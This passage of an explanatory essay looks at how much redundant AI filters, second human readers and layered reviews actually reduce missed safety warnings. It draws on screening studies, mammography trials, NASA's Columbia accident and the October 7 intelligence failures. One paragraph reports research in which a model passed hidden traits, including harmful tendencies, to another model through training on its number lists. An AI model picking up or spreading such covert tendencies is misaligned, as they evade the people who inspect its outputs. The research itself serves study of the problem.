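Models can also share a tendency that affects many items in the same way. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) asked three models to work out from tutoring conversations why a pupil had made a mistake in mathematics. Human experts judged that 21% of cases had too little evidence to tell, but the models said this of only 9% to 10%. When the models misdiagnosed a pupil, they most often blamed a gap in the pupil's understanding of a concept. Two filters with a similar tendency might both treat an angry letter as a complaint about staff manners and leave out the dangerous fault it described.

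Such tendencies can come from training on the same text or from training one model on another's output. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traced similar behaviour in different model families to both causes and to the methods developers use to make models behave well.

Training on another model's output can also pass on traits that nobody can see in that output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on these lists, which contained no words. The original model named the owl about 12% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, and the trained copy did so more than 60% of the time. Harmful tendencies passed on in a similar way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

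The effect generally disappeared when developers had trained the two models from different starting models, called base models. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start from the same internal settings, training one to imitate the other's output moves its settings towards the other's, whatever the output is about.

These experiments didn't test message filters, so it is uncertain whether a tendency to drop certain warnings would spread in the same way. Still, the results give the hospital group a reason to ask suppliers which base model each filter uses and whether either filter was trained on the other's output. Suppliers might not tell them, and filters with different product names may use the same base model.

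Error statistics can't replace those questions. The correlations in this field mostly describe mistakes that models make while trying to answer correctly. Suppose both filters drop every warning about one manufacturer's devices, which make up 2% of real warnings, and independently miss 10% of the rest. Their error correlation is only 0.15, and their joint miss rate is 3.0%. By these measures, the pair is better than any real one in the table above, but the group would still lose every warning about that manufacturer, about ten a year.

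If the test set contained no warnings about the manufacturer, the measured correlation would be zero. A larger test set of the same kind would only make the group more confident in the wrong figure. To find the problem, the group would have to test each important type of warning separately, including types it has no reason to think either filter misses. Even then, the results would apply only if the filters treated real messages the same way as test messages.

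## How much a second reader catches, and how to measure it

Most organizations don't know how many warnings their filters drop, but researchers in two other fields have counted similar misses. Systematic reviewers search thousands of abstracts for the few studies relevant to a medical question, and radiologists search thousands of mammograms for a few cancers. In both fields, two people have traditionally read each item, and AI now does some of that reading.

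### Two people reading the same abstracts

A systematic review aims to cover every study on its question. Reviewers first discard abstracts that look irrelevant, and a relevant study discarded at this stage may never be recovered. Most organizations that produce these reviews therefore recommend that two people screen every abstract independently. Using one person saves about 60% of the screening time, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*.

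Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured how much a second reader adds. They gave 280 volunteers from 60 countries 100 abstracts each and compared their 24,942 decisions with two published reviews. About 12 people read each abstract. One reader caught 86.6% of the relevant studies, and two readers caught 97.5%.

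The second reader therefore caught about four-fifths of what the first one missed. If the readers' misses had been independent, the pair would have missed 1.8% of relevant studies instead of 2.5%. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.06 between their errors, and the trial's margin of error includes zero. The correlation is probably low because many of the misses were lapses of attention, which a second person wouldn't repeat on the same abstract.

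The pair also let through more irrelevant abstracts, 313 in every 1,000 compared with 208 for one reader. Two readers whose errors were independent would have let through 373. The pair's false alarms overlapped more than their misses did, which is the best combination for an any-channel rule. A second layer that worked this well would reduce the number of warnings the hospital group loses from 52 a year to about ten.

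Some other single screeners have done better than these volunteers, and some much worse. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). It also cites work by Pham and colleagues in which relying on one screener substantially changed the conclusions of three of six reviews.

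In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, a crowd of volunteers wrongly rejected 4 of 109 relevant studies. One was a modelling study from before the pandemic, and another was titled "SARS: key factors in crisis management". Both were relevant to controlling COVID-19 but didn't look like papers about it, so more volunteers would probably have rejected them too.

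### Language models as the extra screener

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* concludes that language models catch the same share of relevant abstracts as one human reader, 86.6%, but that people are better at rejecting irrelevant ones. It also cites a result in which a language model cut the second reader's work by 93%.

Results vary by model and by review. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models, all now well behind the best, on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each caught 90% to 100% of the eligible studies and saved people 62% to 97% of the reading. Qwen 2.5 saved more, 76% to 99%, but caught only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies, much as the other two might with a stricter threshold. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large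 language model* describes a model that caught every study the reviewers finally included and saved about 80% of the work. The researchers had refined its instructions over several rounds, so it might do less well on a new subject.

These figures describe one model at a time and don't show how many studies every reader would miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, LLaMA 3.3 caught 67.5% of the eligible studies in a test sample and LLaMA 4 Scout caught 80%. People then settled the cases where the models disagreed or were unsure. If people see only those cases, nobody sees a study that both models confidently reject. The loss would be 6.5% of the eligible studies if the models' misses were independent, but with these catch rates it could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

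According to *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, it is more conservative to have the model screen alongside a person. If either of them can include a study, this arrangement works as an any-channel rule.

### Counting missed cancers

Breast screening programmes can count the cancers they miss because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a mammogram was judged clear and before the next screening. Programmes calculate the share of cancers they catch by dividing the number found at screening by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers.

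A second radiologist adds less than a second abstract reader. In the Danish data behind *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first radiologist caught 63.7% of cancers. Double reading, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements, caught 73.9%, so the second reading recovered only a little over a quarter of what the first had missed. Some cancers were still missed because an arbitrator cleared a scan that one reader had rightly flagged, but many were hard for any reader to see. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

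Lång and colleagues ran a Swedish trial that used AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scans at 8 or above, marks on the suspicious areas. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

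Among the first 80,000 women in a study comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading, the AI group needed 46,345 readings and the double-reading group needed 83,231. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the double-reading group, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and double reading caught 73.8%, with no difference in false alarms.

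Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of cancers missed fell by a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, mostly because screening found more cancers. The percentages imply that it found about 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, most of the 1.4 extra cancers found would apparently not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, but some might never have caused harm. Similarly, a message filter could raise its catch rate by passing on more minor warnings while losing almost as many serious ones as before.

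### A similar reader or a different one

The Swedish trial changed who got a second reading, whether radiologists saw the AI's opinion and how they were instructed to treat the highest scores, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a radiologist with a different kind of reader. In both groups the second radiologist could also see the first one's verdict, so the comparison wasn't with two independent readers.

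It does support using a machine to decide where a second person should look. But unlike the hospital group's system, the AI could not discard anything by itself, because a radiologist still read every scan, including the ones with low scores.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière) combined 13 studies covering about 1.03 million screenings, including the Swedish trial's early results. Programmes with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as those without it. Where AI replaced one reader, the ratio was 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.05. On this evidence, pairing a human reader with AI works about as well as pairing two humans, but no better. However, most of the studies ran the AI on past scans. Women whom only the AI would have called back were not tested at the time, so these studies may undercount the cancers it found.

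Newer results are more favourable. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* reports on a Dutch-led study in which one radiologist and an AI found more cancers than two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it, and this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone.

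AI and radiologists tend to miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested an AI set to catch the same share of cancers as the average first reader in southern Denmark. The AI caught 1,292 cancers and the first readers 1,291. But the AI caught more of the interval cancers (126, compared with 39 for the first readers) and correspondingly fewer of the cancers that screening had found.

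That contrast is smaller than it looks, because interval cancers are by definition the ones that human readers let through, so the first readers were bound to score badly on them. Still, an AI that flags 126 of the about 557 interval cancers could recover up to 23% of the cancers that double reading misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 26 cancers that either the AI or people had missed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those people missed, which suggests that people don't simply overlook the smallest tumours.

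Radiologists and AI still miss many of the same cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 cancers in the second breast of women who had already had the disease. An AI and the radiologists who read the mammograms both caught 205 of them. The AI alone caught 66, the radiologists alone caught 38, and both missed 145. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only 85. The correlation between their errors was 0.54, higher than the average Kohli found between language models.

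### Two AI products on the same scans

A hospital might expect two AI products to differ less from each other than a machine differs from a person. In *Performance of Two Deep Learning–based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection*, Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran two models on 129,434 Norwegian screenings in which radiologists had found 741 cancers. When each model flagged the 3.2% of screenings it scored highest, model A caught 611 of the cancers and model B 606.

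RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads* describes model A as a commercial product trained on data from many countries. The Norwegian Computing Center trained model B on 600,000 Norwegian scans. Despite these different origins, both models caught the same 565 cancers, according to *AI models for breast cancer detection in mammograms*, a trade-press account of the study. Both therefore missed the same 89 cancers, compared with about 24 if their misses had been independent. Their error correlation was 0.60.

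Model B still caught 41 of the 130 cancers that model A missed, nearly a third. With a lower threshold, model A flagged 11.1% of scans instead of 3.2% and caught 685 cancers by itself, 33 more than the two models caught together at the stricter setting. But that required looking at about 10,200 more scans to find 74 more cancers. Adding model B required at most 4,100 more scans to find 41, so it found more cancers per extra scan. A smaller change to the threshold might have done as well as adding model B, because the scans just below model A's threshold probably contain more cancers than lower-scoring ones.

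### Estimating losses from the overlap

The Norwegian study could count joint misses because radiologists had already found the cancers. The hospital group knows only which warnings each layer caught. It might try to estimate how many they all missed with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They net some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the fish in a second netting have marks, the first netting presumably caught about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

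With warnings, layer B acts as the second netting. The share of B's catches that A also caught serves as an estimate of A's overall catch rate, which gives

estimated number of real warnings = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Suppose there are 100 real warnings. Layer A catches 80 and layer B catches 75, including 72 that A also catches. The formula estimates the total number of warnings as 80 × 75 / 72, or about 83. Together the layers catch 80 + 75 − 72, or 83. The group would conclude that it had lost almost no warnings, when it had lost 17.

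The method assumes that the two layers catch warnings independently. Layer A caught 96% of the warnings that B caught but only 80% of all warnings, because B mostly catches easy ones. If the layers had been independent, both would have caught about 60 of the same warnings, and the formula would have given the correct total of 100. A large overlap may not be reassuring, because it also appears when two layers share a blind spot. The example's figures are what one would expect if neither layer could detect 17 of the warnings and the two worked independently on the other 83.

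The same thing happens with real data. The table applies the formula to the two sets of cancers for which someone else had counted how many both readers missed.

| Pair of layers | Caught by both | Caught by one only | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers A and B in the example | 72 | 11 | 0.3 | 17 |
| Two AI models, Norwegian screening | 565 | 87 | 3 | 89 |
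| AI and radiologists, second-breast cancers | 205 | 104 | 12 | 145 |

Collecting more data wouldn't correct these estimates, because warnings that both layers miss appear in neither layer's records. If the layers' misses are positively correlated, as they usually are between AI models, the formula's estimate is too low. The hospital group could therefore treat the result as a minimum. A high estimate is still a reason to act, but a low one is only weak evidence that few warnings are being missed.

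A third channel can help if it finds warnings in another way. Doctors used ultrasound, other scans or a physical examination to find the 145 cancers that AI and radiologists had both missed. For the hospital group, the third channel could be the pharmacist who watches antidote orders. Suppose that in a year the pharmacist discovers 50 poisonings that somebody had already sent a message about, and that both filters had dropped the same eight messages. The joint miss rate for such warnings would be around 16%, though with only 50 cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Cases that reach the group by phone are a less reliable basis for this estimate. Nurses often call because nobody answered their report, so missed warnings will be overrepresented among the calls.

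### Reading what the filter dropped

Sampling the dropped messages doesn't require the layers to be independent. The group takes a random set of these messages, has people read them and counts the real warnings. This is difficult because real warnings are so rare. If the readers find none in *n* messages, the group can be 95% confident that real warnings make up less than about 3/*n* of all dropped messages.

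After reading 3,000 dropped messages without finding a warning, the group could rule out a warning rate above 0.1%. But the pile holds 9,891 messages a week, so 0.1% of it is about ten warnings, as many as the group receives in total. To show that it loses no more than one warning a week, the group would have to read about 30,000 dropped messages, or three weeks' worth, and find no warnings. If a good second layer has already searched the pile, the remaining warnings are rarer and the sample has to be larger.

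Reading more of the messages that nearly passed can make the search faster. For mammograms, Lång and colleagues cite evidence that the AI software in their trial gave scores in the top tenth to between 87% and 90% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Someone searching for missed cancers could therefore find almost half of them by checking the top-scoring tenth of scans. But if they assumed that missed cancers score like caught ones, they would think they had found nearly all of them.

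So the hospital group also has to read some low-scoring messages. It could read one in five of the messages that nearly passed and one in 50 of the rest, then count each warning it finds in the first set as five and each in the second as 50. The estimate will vary widely from sample to sample, since one warning in the second set adds 50 to the total. The readers will miss some warnings too, so it is worth having two people read the sample without seeing the filter's scores.

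The group can also work backwards from harm, as breast screening programmes do when they count interval cancers. After each serious incident, someone searches the earlier messages for any that warned of it and checks what each layer did with them. This takes much less reading than going through the discard pile. But it comes too late for the patient concerned, and it misses dropped warnings that by luck led to no harm.

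### Planting test warnings

The group can plant warnings so that it knows the total in advance. It writes realistic reports of danger, mixes them into the ordinary messages and counts how many both layers drop. It should tell the safety team about the test beforehand, so that no one withdraws a working pump because of a planted report.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the formula that determines how many planted warnings the group needs. If a system fails on each input with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* inputs without failing is

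(1 − p)ⁿ

If the group plants about 300 warnings and the two layers together lose none, it can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%, because at a 1% miss rate the chance of losing none of 299 warnings is just under 5%. To support the same claim, the group needs about 470 planted warnings if one is lost and about 630 if two are lost. To support a joint miss rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 with no losses.

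A good pair of filters can easily fail this test. If the true joint miss rate is 0.5%, half the target, the pair will still miss at least one of 300 planted warnings 78% of the time. But a failed test still lets the group estimate the joint miss rate. Two filters that each miss 10% of warnings, with the 0.39 correlation that Kohli measured, would together miss 13 or 14 of the 300. The group could then put the joint miss rate between about 3% and 8%, and rule out the 1% expected from independent filters.

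A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a high miss rate. One of the five reviews used to test the three language models had only 20 eligible studies, and a model that caught all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such studies. DWP's letter scanner may have been tested on as few as 15 invented documents on a theme, and catching all of them would still allow a miss rate of 18%.

The same limit applies to each type of warning within a larger test. If 30 of the 300 planted warnings describe new kinds of danger and the layers catch every one, the joint miss rate for new dangers could still be above 9%. The 300 warnings also need to describe 300 different situations. If staff reword ten old incidents 30 times each, the result is closer to a test with ten warnings, because a filter that misunderstands an incident will probably misunderstand most versions of it.

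The calculation also assumes that planted warnings are as hard to catch as real ones. In the earlier example of familiar and novel warnings, two similar filters together lost 6.8% of all real warnings, nearly all of them novel. Suppose the group tests that pair with 300 planted warnings, all familiar. The pair would miss only four in 10,000 familiar warnings, so the test would show no losses almost nine times out of ten. The group would then believe that it was losing fewer than 1% of warnings when it was losing 6.8%.

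This mistake is hard to avoid, because people can plant only the dangers they think of. The staff who write the tests are likely to use the same definition of a warning that they gave the suppliers, including its gaps. They also know the message is a warning, so they tend to make the danger plain, while a tired nurse may mention a real one in the last line of a complaint about staffing. If a language model writes the tests, another language model may find them unusually easy to read.

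Old warnings that the filters never handled make better tests than invented ones, because they were once new to somebody and so are more like the next surprise. The group could use the original messages behind coroners' letters, or reports from hospitals outside the group, without adding anything that people learned only afterwards. It should prefer incidents that happened after the filters were trained, since the training data may include accounts of famous earlier ones. Even so, the filters' makers may since have learned to look for the same dangers.

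### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below 1%. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered aircraft software that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested programs gives the chance that they all fail together only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed how much this assumption matters, using three programs that vote by majority, each failing on one input in a million and handling one input a second. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

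An ordinary amount of testing can't establish independence either. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can rule out independence, but confirming it for very reliable programs would take more testing than is feasible.

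The hospital group would face a milder version of this problem if a supplier promised that three independent layers, each missing 10% of warnings, together lose only one in 1,000. The filters could process 3,000 planted warnings overnight, but someone would have to collect 3,000 that were realistic and different from each other. Waiting for 3,000 real warnings would take almost six years.

The result would also apply only to the versions tested. Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could instead fix each fault as it appeared and predict the corrected program's reliability from its past improvement. For six real programs, they estimated that reaching their target reliability would take 19 to 66 years of testing. Suppliers of AI filters change their models much more often than that. If a supplier replaces its model twice a year, each version handles about 260 real warnings, which is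 too few to show that the joint miss rate is below 1%, even if the layers never miss the same warning.

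## Whether separate paths stay separate

A test with planted warnings shows how two layers perform when messages reach both intact. In actual use, the second layer may see only the first one's summaries, or both may send what they flag to the same manager, who throws it away. An organization chart would still show two channels, and testing each layer on its own wouldn't reveal the problem, because it lies in what the layers share.

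### Readers with the same evidence

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a large jury deciding by majority is almost certain to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors' errors are independent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) pointed out that real jurors all hear the same testimony. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, the hair may mislead all of them.

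Suppose a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. Someone who knew the defendant was guilty would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

Dietrich and List therefore split the verdict into two steps. With probability *q*, the evidence points to the truth, meaning that an ideal observer who interpreted it as well as possible would reach the right verdict. Each juror then has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal observer, and the jurors' mistakes in interpreting the evidence are independent. If *M* is the chance that the majority agrees with the ideal observer, then

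chance of a correct majority = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

The second term covers cases where the evidence is misleading but the jury misreads it, and so reaches the right verdict by accident. As the jury grows, *M* approaches 1 and the expression approaches *q*. The middle column of the table assumes that each juror is right about the truth 80% of the time. The last column assumes that each juror is right about what the evidence suggests 80% of the time, and that the evidence is misleading 10% of the time.

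| Jurors | Correct majority, separate evidence | Correct majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

In earlier models, jurors could influence each other or follow a common school of thought. As long as their votes weren't too highly correlated, a growing jury still became almost certain to be right, only more slowly. When jurors share the same evidence, the jury never reaches that near-certainty, however large it gets. Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, likewise concludes that the idea that large groups are infallible is wrong in almost all real applications.

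The hospital group would run into this limit if its first AI system summarized each message and the second system read only the summaries. Suppose the summaries leave out the danger in 5% of real warnings, or 26 a year, so that these look like ordinary complaints. The second system would then flag them only as often as it flags ordinary messages, about 1% of the time. Ten systems reading the same summaries under an any-channel rule would catch two or three of the 26 a year, and would raise about 950 false alarms a week if each system's false alarms were independent of the others'. A single system that read the original messages could do much better.

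A badly written report is a less severe case. If a nurse mentions a wrong dose in the last line of a long complaint about staffing, a second reader may notice it. Additional readers help when evidence is hard to interpret. But if the nurse wrote only that the pump was "playing up again", the report doesn't describe the danger, and somebody has to ask her what happened.

Agreement among readers of the same report can also be misleading. Dietrich and List calculated that even a unanimous vote to convict by ten million jurors might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that each week all ten real warnings would alarm any competent reader, but so would 100 of the hospital group's ordinary messages. A message that alarms every reader then has only a 10 in 110 chance of being a real warning, however many readers there are, and somebody has to examine the pump to learn more.

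### Reviews that inherit their facts

The upper layers of review at NASA depended on the lower ones for their facts. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes the Flight Readiness Review, which examined every engineering risk at four levels before a shuttle launch. The review was adversarial and open to everyone, but top administrators and specialists from other areas relied on the project groups for data and analysis. When a group judged that it was safe to fly despite a known flaw, its evidence went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next review. The upper levels ratified decisions to fly with damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident, and with foam breaking off the fuel tank before the loss of Columbia.

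Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. Engineers had checked the model against debris no larger than 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The team discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces.

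On 24 January the team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight, and stressed how uncertain it was. An hour later McCormack summarized the analysis aloud for the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, without the engineers' charts. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit, but described Crater as the "official evaluation tool" and said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

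The charts might not have changed the managers' minds, because the engineers had themselves concluded that their analysis didn't show a threat to the flight. But the managers who heard the summary had little basis for questioning that conclusion. A second AI system that receives only the first system's confident summary would have similarly little basis for questioning it.

### A reviewer with nothing to compare against

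Even a second reader who sees the original may have no standard for judging it. Zietsman (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that review other AI systems' code. If nobody has written down what the code should do, the reviewer can check only "code against code, not code against intent". Using a model from another company makes shared mistakes somewhat less likely, but the reviewer still has no record of what the customer wanted. Zietsman calls the argument "structural, not empirical".

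Zietsman ran small tests with planted bugs. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes every time. Four models from three families then reviewed five functions that broke industry-specific rules, such as how much fuel an aircraft must keep in reserve. Each model reviewed each function five times. One function violated a medical coding rule, and all four models missed it in all 20 reviews. Automated checks written from the rules caught every bug, but this proves little, because the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were.

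The fuel example partly counts against Zietsman's argument. The code had swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped figures as correct in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake all five times. A different model can evidently supply the missing standard if it has learned the rule, but not if the rule exists only in an organization's internal documents.

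The hospital group has many such facts. A report that a pump delivered 50 millilitres an hour looks ordinary to any model that doesn't have the doctor's prescription for five. Giving the second layer the prescription would probably help more than switching that layer to another company's model.

### Agencies with the same belief

Two organizations can have different evidence and still dismiss it for the same reason. Before the 1973 war, Israel's Military Intelligence continued to believe that Egypt would not attack. After the war, an official commission recommended that the government rely less on this one agency's assessments. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and the Foreign Ministry gained stronger research departments, and Military Intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view.

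On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israeli army's inquiry found an intelligence failure "across multiple levels and organizations", according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The army had considered Hamas a lesser threat than Iran and Hezbollah. According to DW, the inquiry concluded that nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas for years or discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

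The Shin Bet, the domestic security agency responsible for spying on Hamas, reached similar findings in its own inquiry. The agency had received Hamas's plan for a large raid, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, in 2018 and again in 2022. It did not consider the plan a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public (2025). Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence Shin Bet investigation of October 7 massacre released* (2025) reports that the agency never turned the plan into a "reference threat", a scenario to prepare for and check new information against. Its analysts therefore didn't connect weak signs from the summer of 2023 with the plan.

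Officials played down or dismissed assessments that contradicted the prevailing view, as well as signs on the night before the attack, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli political leaders still in denial about responsibility for Hamas October 7th* (2025). A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, later reviewed 25 inquiries, interviewed 80 officials, and concluded that the intelligence Israel already had "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Senior officers had warned in 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening, but the army did not change its readiness, according to Israel National News.

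Other officials couldn't disagree because they didn't have the information. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's chief of staff knew nothing about Jericho Wall. All Israel News reports that the head of the army's Operations Brigade knew nothing about it either.

These findings are about the army and the Shin Bet, so they don't show whether analysts at the Mossad or the Foreign Ministry held the same view. The army and the Shin Bet were also investigating themselves, and each had a reason to present the mistake as widely shared. An independent inquiry was still blocked when the army published its findings. A critic quoted by The Irish Times argued that the government's policy of treating Hamas as an asset had influenced the officials below it. If so, the agencies may have shared a belief partly because they served the same government.

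JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* quotes an interviewee who emphasized a different problem, that reports came in separately from several agencies and nobody put them together. This matters because people who share a belief can more easily dismiss weak evidence against it when they see one sign at a time. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, and each of five independent signs is three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming than if one isn't. Any one sign raises the chance to only 0.3%, which an analyst could reasonably dismiss. All five together raise it to about 20%.

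So the analysts should judge the evidence separately, but somebody then has to see all of it. In the hospital group, five wards might each report a small dosing error with the same model of pump. If everyone believes the latest software update fixed the pump, each ward's manager will probably blame the nurse.

In Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7*, a veteran of Military Intelligence recommended recruiting analysts from different backgrounds and transferring staff between agencies. Newcomers may question assumptions that existing staff take for granted, although regular transfers could also spread one agency's beliefs to the others. The hospital group could write down in advance what evidence would show that the pump isn't fixed, such as three dosing errors in a month. Staff would then have to reconsider whether the pump was fixed when those errors occurred,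 even if each one had an innocent explanation.

### Three requests and one manager

While Columbia was in orbit, NASA staff tried to get military photographs of its damaged wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they made three separate requests:

| Day of flight | Who asked | Who received the request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, head of the group that reviewed launch photographs | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center |
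| 6 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at Johnson Space Center |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson |

The requests came from different offices and took different routes. Austin and Hale each contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for cameras that could photograph the shuttle. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said they didn't. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team directly, and later said she hadn't known it wanted pictures. On the seventh day, 90 minutes after Hale's call had started the work, NASA cancelled it, which ended all three requests.

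The decision was partly a response to what Hale had started, but the engineers thought the managers had considered their request and refused it. A manager at United Space Alliance had told the team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory" need. But the engineers couldn't show that the need was mandatory without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed pictures to find that out. The Mission Management Team never discussed the requests at its formal meetings, according to Spaceflight Now, so the engineers couldn't learn the managers' reasons from the record.

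Other routes for the request led to the same people. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The next day, Barbara Conte of Mission Operations offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he believed the shuttle managers would still have to support it. Conte and a colleague raised it with a flight director anyway. He checked, was told the managers didn't want pictures, and wrote that he considered it "a dead issue".

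The safety staff were supposed to be an independent check. A manager in the headquarters safety office, which NASA created after Challenger, raised the idea of pictures with two safety officials. One had heard that the strike was within past experience. The other, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle managers. Vaughan explains that the presidential commission had wanted the headquarters office to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Instead, each NASA centre kept its own safety office, which reported to the centre's director and was funded by the activities it was meant to oversee. The safety staff couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers' assessments.

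A week after NASA cancelled its request for images of the shuttle Columbia, it accepted a Defense Department offer to help, but only at low priority, because the Mission Management Team had already concluded that the foam strike was not a danger. Nobody took any pictures of the shuttle. By then a NASA liaison officer had asked the military to confirm future requests through the official channel, which would have made it even harder to bypass the managers.

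### Machinery common to every channel

A computer system can bring separate paths together, as a manager can. In January 2023, the US system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways failed, and so did its backup. The Federal Aviation Administration briefly halted departures across the country. It found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronizing the main database with the backup. A backup has to copy the main system to be useful, so it can copy mistakes too. If the hospital group's second filter reads a live copy of the first one's mailbox, a message deleted from the mailbox may also disappear from the copy.

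A shared outside supplier can create the same problem for organizations that have no other connection. In November 2025 a cyberattack disabled CodeRED, a commercial service that many local governments in the United States used to send emergency alerts. Two neighbouring counties that both relied on it could not have covered for each other. A county that sent its alerts as calls, texts and emails would have lost all three if they all went through CodeRED. The hospital group could make the same mistake by buying filters from two companies that run on the same cloud service.

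Engineers often add a part that detects a failure and switches to the backup. Downer points out that this part is a single point of failure. Giving it a backup would require another part to choose between the two, and so on without end. Engineers therefore try to make the switching part simpler than the parts it manages, though it often becomes complicated too. A person can do the switching instead, but people also make mistakes. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland airliner responded to the failure of one of its two engines by shutting down the other.

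For the hospital group, the equivalent part might be a program that sends each message to both filters and collects their answers. Suppose it loses 1% of messages. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of warnings would together miss 1%, but the program raises that to about 2%. Adding a third independent filter would reduce the rate only to 1.1%, because almost all the remaining losses occur in the program. A majority vote needs some shared component to count the votes, but under an any-channel rule each filter can collect its own messages and deliver what it flags directly to the safety team.

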